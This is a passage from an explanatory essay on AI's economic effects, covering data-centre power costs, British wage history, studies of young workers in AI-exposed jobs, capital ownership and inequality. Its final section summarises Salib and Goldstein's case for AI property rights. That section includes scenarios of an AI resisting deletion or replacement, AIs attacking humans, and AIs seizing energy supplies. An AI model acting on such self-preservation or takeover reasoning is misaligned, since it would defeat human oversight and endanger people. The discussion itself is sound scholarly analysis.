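Better cost-sharing rules would remove only part of the burden. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if developers built all 371 data-centre projects they have announced in Texas, totalling 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. Household electricity costs in summer would rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 9 per cent of the current national average price. Roughly two thirds of the increase would come through the wholesale market, where households and data centres bid for the same electricity, and the rest through charges for power lines. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on the weather.

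Many announced projects may never open, but even with only a quarter of the announced demand, the wholesale part of the increase is still 60 per cent as large. If firms can build gas plants beside the data centres, the total increase falls from 1.64 to 0.92 cents. Nobody can add to the supply of land in the same way, and none of these studies measures how data centres have affected land prices.

#### Access to the grid

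Scarce supply can also cause shortages. In the Texas model, if nobody builds new plants or lines, unmet demand equals 9.5 to 13.4 per cent of the electricity delivered. The size of the shortage depends heavily on where data centres are built. Adding 5 gigawatts of them near Houston leaves 34.5 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet in a season, while adding the same amount at Childress, a small town in the north-west, leaves more than 500 times as much. Zhou and colleagues find that building both new power lines and new plants removes the shortage everywhere.

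But construction takes time. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), which follows American counties from 2010 to 2024, finds a lag in grid construction three years after the first data centres arrive. PJM is already short of spare capacity. For the year from June 2027, it wanted a reserve of 20 per cent, enough to limit expected shortages to about one in ten years. It reports that it secured only 14.4 per cent, and blames the surge in data-centre demand and problems in global supply chains. Households there stay connected but face higher bills and a higher risk of blackouts.

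## What have past machines and AI so far done to pay?

Optimists and pessimists about AI and wages usually cite different parts of history. Optimists point out that British workers became much richer over the nineteenth century as machines spread. Pessimists reply that those workers waited decades for most of the gain. They add that the number of working horses also grew in the age of steam, but fell after the petrol engine arrived and never recovered.

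### Britain's long wait

In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compared the growth of British output per worker with the growth of real wages:

| | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

In the first sixty years after 1780, wages grew by about 0.2 per cent a year, which few people would notice over a working life. They grew faster than output in the next sixty years, too late to help anyone who had started work in 1780. By 1900, output per worker was about 2.8 times its 1780 level and the real wage about 2.5 times, so wages had mostly caught up.

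Historians have long disputed the wage figures. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in 1983 that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s, using new data on earnings and prices and allowing for unemployment and the number of dependants. Gregory Clark has since argued for faster growth, and much of his disagreement with Feinstein and Allen is about how to measure the cost of living.

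Nicholas Crafts raised a different objection in a 2022 article on slow wage growth in the Industrial Revolution. He agrees that output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy, but finds that the labour share changed little. Both can be true if what workers bought became more expensive relative to what they made. Suppose a spinner's pay buys 40 per cent more cloth than her grandmother's did, but bread and rent have risen much faster than cloth. Her employer may be paying her the same share of what she produces, yet her family eats little better. On this account, expensive food and housing slowed the growth of real wages more than factory owners keeping the gains did, so the period is a weaker precedent for machines taking income from workers.

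Allen's own explanation resembles Korinek and Suh's race between automation and capital accumulation. New technology increased the demand for capital, and the profit rate doubled. Wages began to keep pace with output only after owners had reinvested enough of their profits. But Britain was also at war with France for most of 1793–1815, it restricted grain imports until 1846, and its population roughly doubled between 1801 and 1851. Any of these could have held real wages down even without new machines.

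Some workers also did much worse than the averages. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) that real wages for cotton weavers did not rise for decades, even as cotton became one of the country's largest industries. Many weavers never shared in the later recovery, which mostly benefited people in other trades.

That recovery happened in an economy where machines needed operators, mechanics and clerks. It is good evidence that wages can catch up after a long delay in such an economy, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if machines didn't need people.

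### Why horses did not recover

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Their numbers had kept growing long after steam railways replaced them in long-distance transport, because the railways also created work for them carrying passengers and freight to and from stations. Cars, lorries and tractors then took over nearly all of the remaining work within a few decades.

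In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), Clark gives similar figures for England, where the number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below 2 million by 1924. He observes that every horse could have kept its job at some wage, but that this wage was too low to pay for its feed. The man who made staples, too, could have kept his job only at a wage too low to live on.

Horses also competed with people for land. Around 1915, American farmers used roughly a quarter of their harvested cropland to grow feed for horses and mules. Once tractors could do the animals' work, landowners could earn more by growing other things on that land.

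The comparison with horses holds in two respects. A worker can come to cost more to keep than her work is worth, even while she is still able to do it. This can happen even after machines have raised demand for her work over a long period. The number of American horses had grown for decades by 1900, but it later fell.

The comparison between horses and human workers fails in other respects. Horses could do little besides pull and carry, whereas a weaver's children could become railway clerks. Optimists rely most on this difference, and it explains much of why workers fared better than horses in the twentieth century. But AGI, by definition, could also do the clerk's job, so people could not escape it by changing trades.

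Horses also owned nothing, so they had no rent to live on when tractors replaced them. People can own land, shares and machines, though many own very little, and they can vote for taxes and pensions. Owners decided how many horses to breed, so the number of horses fell quickly once keeping them was no longer profitable. Human births are not tied to the demand for labour in this way. The comparison is therefore a reasonable warning about wages, but a poor forecast for people who have property or political power.

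### Young workers in exposed jobs

Most studies of AI and employment look for early displacement, where employers need fewer people for work that AI can do. The best-known is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). It uses monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks, then compares employment across the groups for workers of different ages.

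Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The widely quoted figure of 19 per cent is the gap between these results. If employment started at 100 in both, it ended at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19 per cent below 110. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure doesn't mean that 19 per cent of the most exposed jobs disappeared.

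Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment grew by about 6 per cent across the whole sample, and by 4 per cent even in the most exposed group. Workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, so the jobs they lost in exposed occupations were only about half a per cent of all jobs in the sample.

Firms adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. Starting pay for young recruits shows no clear relationship with exposure to AI, and base pay for people who stayed in their jobs grew only slightly more slowly in exposed occupations. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Still, these small differences in pay contrast with most models of automation, in which wages adjust. Employers may be reluctant to cut pay in the short run, so wages could respond later.

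Several details point to AI as a cause. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more as a collaborator. The gap also kept widening after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the study leaves out technology firms and computer occupations.

Other details suggest that AI may not have caused all of it. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for education halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 percentage points to 9. The smaller figure is the better estimate if the pandemic damaged recent graduates' skills, but if AI is especially good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect the study was meant to measure.

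The size of the gap also depends heavily on the data. In a large government survey, the most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, a difference within the margin of error. In the payroll records, they fell behind by 13.2 points over the same period. The three economists write in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* (2026), that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and that recent revisions to the survey explain part of it. This sixfold difference leaves a lot of doubt about how far the payroll result applies to the whole country.

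The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates these figures every month. In October 2026 it reported that the decline among young workers in exposed occupations had deepened, with faint signs of the same pattern up to age 34. Over the past year, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was much smaller for young women than for young men. Young women's employment fell by 5.4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 3.6 per cent in the least exposed fifth. Young men's employment fell by 3.1 per cent in the most exposed fifth and rose by 1.1 per cent in the least exposed fifth.

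### AI or remote work?

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring is due to working from home. Beginners are harder to supervise and train at a distance, so firms with remote staff may prefer experienced recruits. The jobs people can do at home are largely those that language models can help with, such as software development and consulting. Occupations rank similarly on exposure to remote work and exposure to AI, with a correlation of 0.77.

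Lambert and Schindler's data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. High exposure to either AI or remote work, taken separately, predicts a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires. When they include both at once, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. They also find that firms and regions that advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer juniors, which suggests that remote work itself mattered.

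Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same measure of remote work to their payroll data, and the gap between the most and least exposed young workers narrowed only from about 18 points to 15. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler take their hires from online career profiles and classify people as junior by their role, while the payroll study uses age. Exposed occupations have also done worse among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which may be the strongest evidence for Brynjolfsson and colleagues' view.

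Remote work fits the timing better than AI does, at least for the start of the decline. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began falling in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. It also suggests that remote work split junior jobs into separate routine tasks, which made them easier to hand to AI. If so, the two causes worked together, and no statistical method could fully separate their effects.

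The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earn less than those in other occupations. He found no consistent negative effect in occupations exposed to AI (Temple University, *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young job seekers*, 2026).

### Recent graduates

In June 2026, the unemployment rate was 5.7 per cent for recent American graduates and 4.1 per cent for all workers, and many of the graduates blame AI, according to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026).

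Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used government survey data for June, July and August 2026 to test whether AI had raised recent graduates' unemployment. They chose the summer because graduates' unemployment is especially high then, and 2026 because it might be the first year when workplaces used enough AI for an effect to show. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who want a job but aren't looking for one adds nearly 2 percentage points to the rate, but there is still no significant increase. Fairlie and Wu found some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that allow remote work.

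The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over three years for young workers both with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less exposed to AI. That is a good reason to doubt that AI is the main cause of the weak job market, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect in particular occupations.

These results conflict less with the Stanford study than they appear to. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll data fell by only about 2 per cent, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in more exposed ones. A graduate who hoped to write software but now works in a shop counts as employed, so the unemployment rate doesn't capture that she may be earning much less than she expected.

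### Danish workers who use chatbots

Exposure measures show what AI could do in a job, not whether workers use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, instead asked 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces about their use of AI chatbots in late 2024. The workers came from eleven exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism and software development. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared users with similar non-users before and after chatbots appeared.

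A study of Danish workers found no difference in earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day. Danish firms can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, so rigid employment law is an unlikely explanation.

Young people's employment in exposed occupations declined in Denmark, as in the United States, but it declined no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that firms were replacing beginners with chatbots by 2024.

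The study is weaker evidence about AI's effect on a whole occupation. If chatbots let some translation agencies cut their prices, agencies without chatbots have to cut theirs too, and translators at both could lose pay. Comparing pay at the two kinds of agency would then show no difference. The gains from AI were also small at the time. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), reported average time savings of 3 per cent. Even if all of that had gone to workers, their pay would have risen by only about 3 per cent.

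Chatbot users who moved to a new occupation did gain, with earnings that grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. They were too few to affect the average, and people who change jobs successfully may differ from others in ways unrelated to chatbots.

### Wages and the labour share

National statistics don't yet show a collapse in American pay. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, real average hourly earnings rose by about 1 per cent during 2025. But the labour share in businesses outside farming was 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of that year, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

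Pay can rise while the labour share falls, as Trammell's formula for total wages implies. AI can't have caused most of the long decline in the American labour share, which fell from about 63 per cent in 2000 to about 57 per cent in 2016, years before ChatGPT was released.

Japan has done worse. Its labour ministry reported falling real wages in every year from 2022 to 2025. A finance ministry survey put companies' labour share at about 54 per cent in fiscal 2024, the lowest in roughly half a century. The two countries measure the share differently, so the similar level means little. Prices in Japan rose faster than pay, largely because imports became more expensive, and this would have happened without AI. So a fall in real wages or the labour share is not a sign of automation without other evidence linking the two.

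The payroll and survey studies can provide some of that evidence by comparing workers who are more and less exposed to AI in the same economy. On balance, they suggest that modest early displacement may be under way among young Americans. They can't show what wages would be if machines could do every kind of work, because every worker in the data can still move to a job that AI does badly. Good wage figures today are as consistent with Korinek and Suh's scenario, in which wages rise and then collapse, as with the optimists' forecast.

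Falling pay among experienced workers in many unrelated occupations at once would be a stronger warning, because it would suggest that workers could no longer escape pay cuts by changing occupations. The Stanford data show no sign of this up to June 2026.

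## Would income from capital make up for lost wages?

For humans as a group, income from property could make up for lost wages many times over, provided humans own the machines. In the example with land, the workforce and the stock of equipment both grew 1,000-fold while the amount of land stayed the same, and humans' total wages fell by half. If humans own everything and AIs own nothing, all the other income goes to people too:

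| | Income before | Income after | Change per worker, plot or machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 60 | 30 | Half as much |
| Landowners | 10 | 5,012 | 501 times as much |
| Owners of other capital | 30 | 15,036 | Half as much |
| Owners of AIs | none | 30,041 | Each AI earns a human wage |
| Everyone | 100 | 50,119 | |

Humans together receive about 500 times as much as before. These figures don't subtract the cost of building and running the AIs and equipment, but even if that cost took 90 per cent of the machines' earnings, humans would still have more than 90 times their old income. But people who own only their labour receive half as much as before.

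The last column shows that owning capital isn't always enough. There are 1,000 times as many machines but only 501 times as much output, so each machine earns half of what it used to. Someone who owned ten machines and spent all the income from them instead of buying more would lose half her income, just as a worker would. This example isn't a forecast, because better technology could raise the return on every machine. In it, the gains go to people who pay for the new machines or who own land, which nobody can copy.

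Workers would need to own only 0.06 per cent of the property to replace the 30 they lost in wages. If they also wanted to keep their old homes and the fields that grew their food, they would need about 3 per cent, which is more than many people own, because land rents have risen so much.

### Who owns wealth now

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. According to the Federal Reserve's accounts for 2024, the poorer half of American households held about 2.5 per cent of household wealth, counting pension rights but not Social Security. The World Inequality Report 2022 estimated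 that the poorer half of the world's adults had 2 per cent of all wealth and the richest tenth had 76 per cent.

It also matters what people own. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel think almost no asset is less suited to profiting from automation than a cheap house. Most of a house's value must come from the building and from being near other people, since the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Homeowners may therefore gain less from owning land than the table might suggest. Still, owning a home protects people from rising rents, and the Gini coefficient doesn't measure that protection.

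Company shares seem more likely to gain from automation, but fewer people own them. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans had no shares, and the Gini coefficient for ownership of listed shares appears to be well over 0.9. Stakes in AI start-ups probably belong to even fewer people, since most savers can't buy shares in a private company. They can own a small stake indirectly, for instance by buying shares in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today, so the part of the economy that ordinary savers can invest in directly is shrinking.

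Poor countries are in a similar position to poor households. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they had plenty of workers who became much more productive with imported equipment. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once machines can replace workers, after which a country's income would depend on how much capital it started with. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and foreigners own much of what lies in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

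### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (September 2026) gives three scenarios for the United States. Its model covers AI's effects on cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. In the modest scenario, AI matters about as much as the internet did. In the substantial one, it can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most of that work without it. In the extreme one, AI does nearly a third of all work in the economy, mostly by replacing people, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

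In the table, output without AI is 100 and workers receive 60 of it, as they do today. The last two rows follow from Anthropic's figures in the first two.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total wages | 60.4 | 60.8 | 59.8 |
| Income from capital | 41.2 | 47.5 | 72.6 |

In the extreme scenario, workers receive 45.2 per cent of 132.4, or 59.8, slightly less than the 60 they would have received without AI. This fits Anthropic's statement that total labour income barely changes. Capital income rises by 81 per cent and accounts for the whole gain. Even in the substantial scenario, about nine tenths of the extra output goes to capital.

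In the extreme scenario of the working paper *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), pay in cognitive occupations ends up 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations ends up 34 per cent higher. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Among workers with no savings, an electrician would therefore gain and an accountant would probably lose.

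The electrician's gain depends on robots being unable to do her job. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why their scenarios stop at 2030. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, and some economists who reviewed the work thought the extreme one was better read as a thought experiment.

Owners of capital gain so much in these scenarios partly because firms can't build data centres and machines quickly enough to meet demand. Korinek and colleagues explain that in standard models investors eventually build enough to bring the return on capital back to normal, and the gains then go to wages. Caselli and Manning's proof relies on this mechanism, which works only if somebody saves enough to pay for the new capital. Korinek and colleagues do not model people's decisions to save or show which households own the capital. Other economists' models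 of who saves reach very different conclusions.

### If savings come out of wages

*Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, describes an economy in which smart machines can eventually leave everyone worse off. People work and save when young, then spend everything they have when old, leaving nothing to their children. The young can either write computer code or do work that machines can't (Kotlikoff's example is the priesthood).

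Suppose code becomes more capable and lasts longer. Demand for coders rises, and some workers in other jobs, such as priests, switch to writing software. Everyone's pay goes up, so the young save more, and firms invest the savings in equipment. But as lasting code accumulates, firms need fewer people to write new code. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, describes young coders as competing with dead ones, whose code is still in use. Young coders' pay falls, they save less, and the next generation has less equipment to work with. If the stock of equipment shrinks enough, output falls despite more and better code, and people end up worse off than if code had never improved.

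*Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) studies a simpler economy in which firms can produce either with people and capital or with robots alone. A version with invented numbers shows how better machines can shrink output. K units of capital working with people produce 20√K, and half of that goes to wages. Workers save half their pay, which becomes the next generation's capital, and all capital wears out after one generation. The economy starts with 25 units of capital and produces 100. Workers earn 50 and save 25, so the next generation also starts with 25 units.

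Someone then invents a robot that produces 2.5 for each unit of capital invested in it. Capital used by workers earns only 2 per unit, so its owners move 9 of their 25 units into robots. Each of the 16 units still used by workers then also earns 2.5.

| | Capital | Output | Wages | Income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robot | 25 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| The generation when it arrives | 25 | 102.5 | 40 | 62.5 |
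| Every later generation | 20 | 90 | 40 | 50 |

Wages fall to 40, so workers save 20 instead of 25. Output is soon 10 per cent lower than before the invention, even though technology is better. The robot benefits people who were already old when it arrived and leaves everyone younger worse off.

A small bequest would prevent the decline in output. If the old left 5 of their 62.5 for their children to invest, capital would stay at 25 and output at 102.5. If every generation left 40 per cent of its capital income, capital would grow by 20 units each generation. But wages would be 40 either way, so bequests would help only the children who received them. Sachs and colleagues find that better robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when the saving rate is low, and that transfers between generations could make all of them better off.

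The decline is therefore only as plausible as the assumption that old people leave so little. Kotlikoff sees hardly any evidence that people in rich countries care much about the next generation's finances. He also says that journal after journal rejected the paper as too conjectural. But people can leave money without meaning to. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that around half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned to. The richest owners would also struggle to spend everything before they died. So a lasting fall in output seems less likely than the model suggests, but the fall in wages doesn't depend on bequests being small.

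### If the owners do the saving

In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) object that most American wage earners live from one pay cheque to the next. In their models, owners of capital save, as do skilled workers in some versions, while everyone else spends all they earn. A fall in wages then doesn't reduce investment.

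They also distinguish robots from other capital, such as buildings and vehicles. A new robot competes with workers, but it needs a building and tools just as a new worker would. Adding robots therefore makes buildings and tools more profitable, so owners invest in more of them. The extra buildings and tools also make human workers more productive, which pushes wages back up.

In the main version of Berg and colleagues' model, real wages fall at first and eventually rise above their old level. They warn that this "can easily take generations", so somebody who started work when wages fell might retire before they recovered. They also try versions in which robots can do only some tasks, compete only with unskilled workers, or work in only one part of the economy. In every version, output per person rises by 30 to 240 per cent in the long run and inequality gets much worse. Ordinary workers in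 these models own nothing, so they receive no income from capital while they wait for wages to recover.

Even this slow recovery happens only if the return on robots falls as owners build more of them. In Trammell's two-sector model, a machine working alone earned the same return no matter how many machines there were, and wages never recovered.

Saving may also determine how fast the economy grows. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which annual growth is 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds to automation. He too finds substantial losses for households that live hand to mouth.

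### Capital in the 22nd Century

If the rich do most of the saving and machines can run without workers, a few families could end up owning nearly everything. Trammell and his co-author, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reach this conclusion by revisiting the economist Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013). Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because rich people save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns on their investments.

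Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. When the rich accumulated capital faster than the workforce grew, the return on it fell and wages rose, because a worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. But a robot that needs no worker to operate it stays useful however many other robots there are. With full automation, rising wages would no longer offset the growth of large fortunes, and almost all income would go to the owners of capital.

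Incomes would then become as unequal as wealth is now. If everyone's savings were in the same mix of assets, the American Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel suggest it might reach about 0.95, because the rich own most of the shares. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

The gap could keep growing after that. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and both earn 20 per cent a year on it. One saves nine tenths of its income and the other saves half, so their fortunes grow by 18 and 10 per cent a year. After 50 years, the first family is about 3,900 times as rich as it was and the second 117 times. The second family's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to about 3 per cent, even though it is much richer than when it started.

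The danger is to people who start with nothing or spend what they have. Today, someone who loses her savings can get a job and rebuild them. If wages were negligible, Trammell and Patel argue, neither she nor her heirs could ever recover. The young would also depend on gifts from their parents, because they couldn't save from wages. If parents kept their wealth until they died and lived much longer than people do now, their children could spend most of their lives far poorer than they would be after inheriting.

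Trammell and Patel also expect the rich to keep earning higher returns, partly because they can invest in private companies. AI could reduce this advantage by helping small savers pool their money and value private companies. Scott Alexander argued that AI would fix people's wealth rankings in place, assuming that everyone would have equally good investment advice. But even with the same advice and returns, people who saved more would become richer relative to those who saved less.

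#### Would capital take everything?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that it would approach 100 per cent. If people remain even slightly useful alongside machines, capital's share can get that high only if capital grows without limit. Investors would have to find it worthwhile to build another machine no matter how many already existed.

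Rapid progress makes this harder, because it makes existing machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a return of 3 per cent, a machine has to earn 33 per cent of its price every year. Once new machines earned less than that, investment would only replace old ones, and capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 per cent. If labour's share fell to 30 per cent, half of today's, total wages would still rise if output more than doubled.

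It isn't clear that 33 per cent is a high bar. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5 per cent under full automation, and the return on a robot factory that could copy itself in a year would easily exceed 33 per cent. Scarce land may well stop capital from growing without limit, as Albrecht also suggests, but that wouldn't necessarily help workers. His model has only capital and labour, so any income that doesn't go to capital goes to wages. In an economy with land, that income could go to landowners instead, as in the second land formula, where 99 per cent of income went to land and wages nearly disappeared. Trammell and Patel also expect nearly all income to go to natural resources eventually, though perhaps not for a long time.

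Owners of capital might also spend some of their income on other people's work. In Patel's interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas, of Google DeepMind, expects services to stay scarce when customers value having a human involved. In the economy with land, if owners spent 1 per cent of their income on human services, workers would receive about 500, compared with the 60 they earned before AI. They still couldn't afford as much land as before, because rents would have risen 501-fold.

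The owners' spending on such services may depend on how many owners there are. One person can watch only so many ballets, however rich she is, while a thousand people with the same total income might buy far more tickets. If a few families owned nearly everything, demand for human work could also be lower.

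## What happens if AIs own property themselves?

If AIs could own property, humans would no longer receive all the income from machines and land. Humans' combined wealth could still grow for centuries while their share of the total shrank almost to nothing, and many people might no longer be able to afford land. Even so, one of the most developed arguments for giving AIs property rights is that doing so would keep humans safe.

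### Trade instead of conflict

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, legal scholar Salib and philosopher Goldstein propose that AIs about as capable as people should be able to own property, sign contracts and sue for damages. Their argument doesn't require AIs to be conscious, and they point out that companies already have all three rights.

Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. The company can alter or delete it and keeps whatever it earns. Suppose an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by only 40 per cent. The owner would gain by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, and the AI would have a reason to resist, because deletion would stop it from pursuing its goals. Courts and police would side with the owner, so the AI might see humans in general as a threat.

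Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack or ignore the other side. An attack means anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including deleting an AI. The payoffs are invented, and mainly their order matters:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

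Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they would have gotten 3,000 each if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AIs wouldn't help, since they already expect humans to delete them.

A law against deleting AIs would help only in some cases. Suppose it forces humans to leave obedient AIs 1,500 of the 5,000 that humans would otherwise get from a one-sided attack. AIs would then prefer obeying to fighting, which would get them 1,000, and humans would prefer the remaining 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, no split would work, because AIs would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans with less than 3,000. AIs might also doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that reduces their own share.

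Trade is different because both sides gain. In the model, each side gets 3 if they trade and 1 if they don't. Contracts make this possible, because without them a buyer could take the goods and refuse to pay. AIs also need property rights, so that their owners can't confiscate what they earn, and the right to sue, so that humans can't extort good terms by threatening to destroy them.

A side can gain up to 5,000 by attacking and only 3 from one exchange, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, whereas an attack ends the trading. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. War is still possible, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant AIs these rights early, to signal that humans intend to trade.

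They leave out impatience, and say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. This is true only if both sides are patient enough. If each exchange is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of them is worth

3 / (1 − δ)

which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that saw a 0.1 per cent chance of trade ending after each exchange would value all future trade at about 3,000, so it would prefer to attack. The threshold depends on the invented payoffs, but peace clearly requires both sides to expect trade to last. That in turn requires humans to keep having something to sell.

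### What could humans sell?

Humans could sell land and other resources, but only until AIs had bought everything they could put to better use. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would then depend on human labour. They expect AIs eventually to do every valuable task with fewer resources than people need, so they rely on comparative advantage, as Noah Smith does, to argue that trade would continue.

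One example is an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own computers by steering a repair robot, but that would use computing time it could have spent on primes. It might do better to hire a person in exchange for something it can produce with little computing time, such as the formula for a vaccine. Because there are infinitely many primes, the AI always has a better use for its computing time than repairs, however capable it becomes.

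This works if chips are the scarce resource, because people don't need AI chips to live. If energy is scarce, employing a person uses up what the AI needs most, because people need energy to live. The AI would then do better to seize the energy supply and "let humans starve in the dark". The man who made staples had the same problem, because the AIs could make better use of his raw material.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more powerful AI could end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, which would leave chips as the scarce resource. But AIs that are short of chips have a strong reason to manufacture more, and every new chip needs electricity and space. If they keep building, energy or land seems likely to become the tighter limit eventually, at least on Earth, and that is the case in which human labour would be worth least.

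They also cite evidence that trade discourages violence between humans. In one randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This gives some support to the idea that shared economic interests change behaviour, but both sides in that conflict are human, and humans can't copy themselves as AIs can.

### Would AIs end up owning nearly everything?

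One objection to giving AIs property rights is that they would soon own nearly everything. Salib and Goldstein mostly treat this as a question of power, since a rich AI could buy weapons or pay for research to make itself more capable. They reply that property makes little difference for an AI that humans can easily switch off, or for one that could defeat humanity without losing anything. It matters for AIs between those extremes, but in their model those AIs would attack anyway if they had no rights.

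They concede that rights could make matters worse if an AI used the years of peace to become unbeatable. To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. AIs could not improve themselves without human oversight or spend money on weapons or political influence, and they might have to report how they used their computing power. AIs would also have no right to copy themselves freely. A court could fine an AI for violations, but only if AIs could own money.

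Salib and Goldstein also argue that peace depends on how much a war would destroy and who would win. If a war destroyed 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40 per cent, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each more than that. But the same reasoning allows very unequal splits. If AIs had a 95 per cent chance of winning, they could expect 76 per cent from a war and humans only 4 per cent. Humans would then accept any share above 4 per cent to avoid war. This calculation doesn't show whether AIs would keep to such a split.

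In reply to a reader's objection, Salib accepted that AIs might come to hold almost all property. He argued that total wealth would be so large that humans could still be immensely rich by today's standards, and compared them to South Korea, which grew rich by trading with much larger economies.

#### Two centuries of saving

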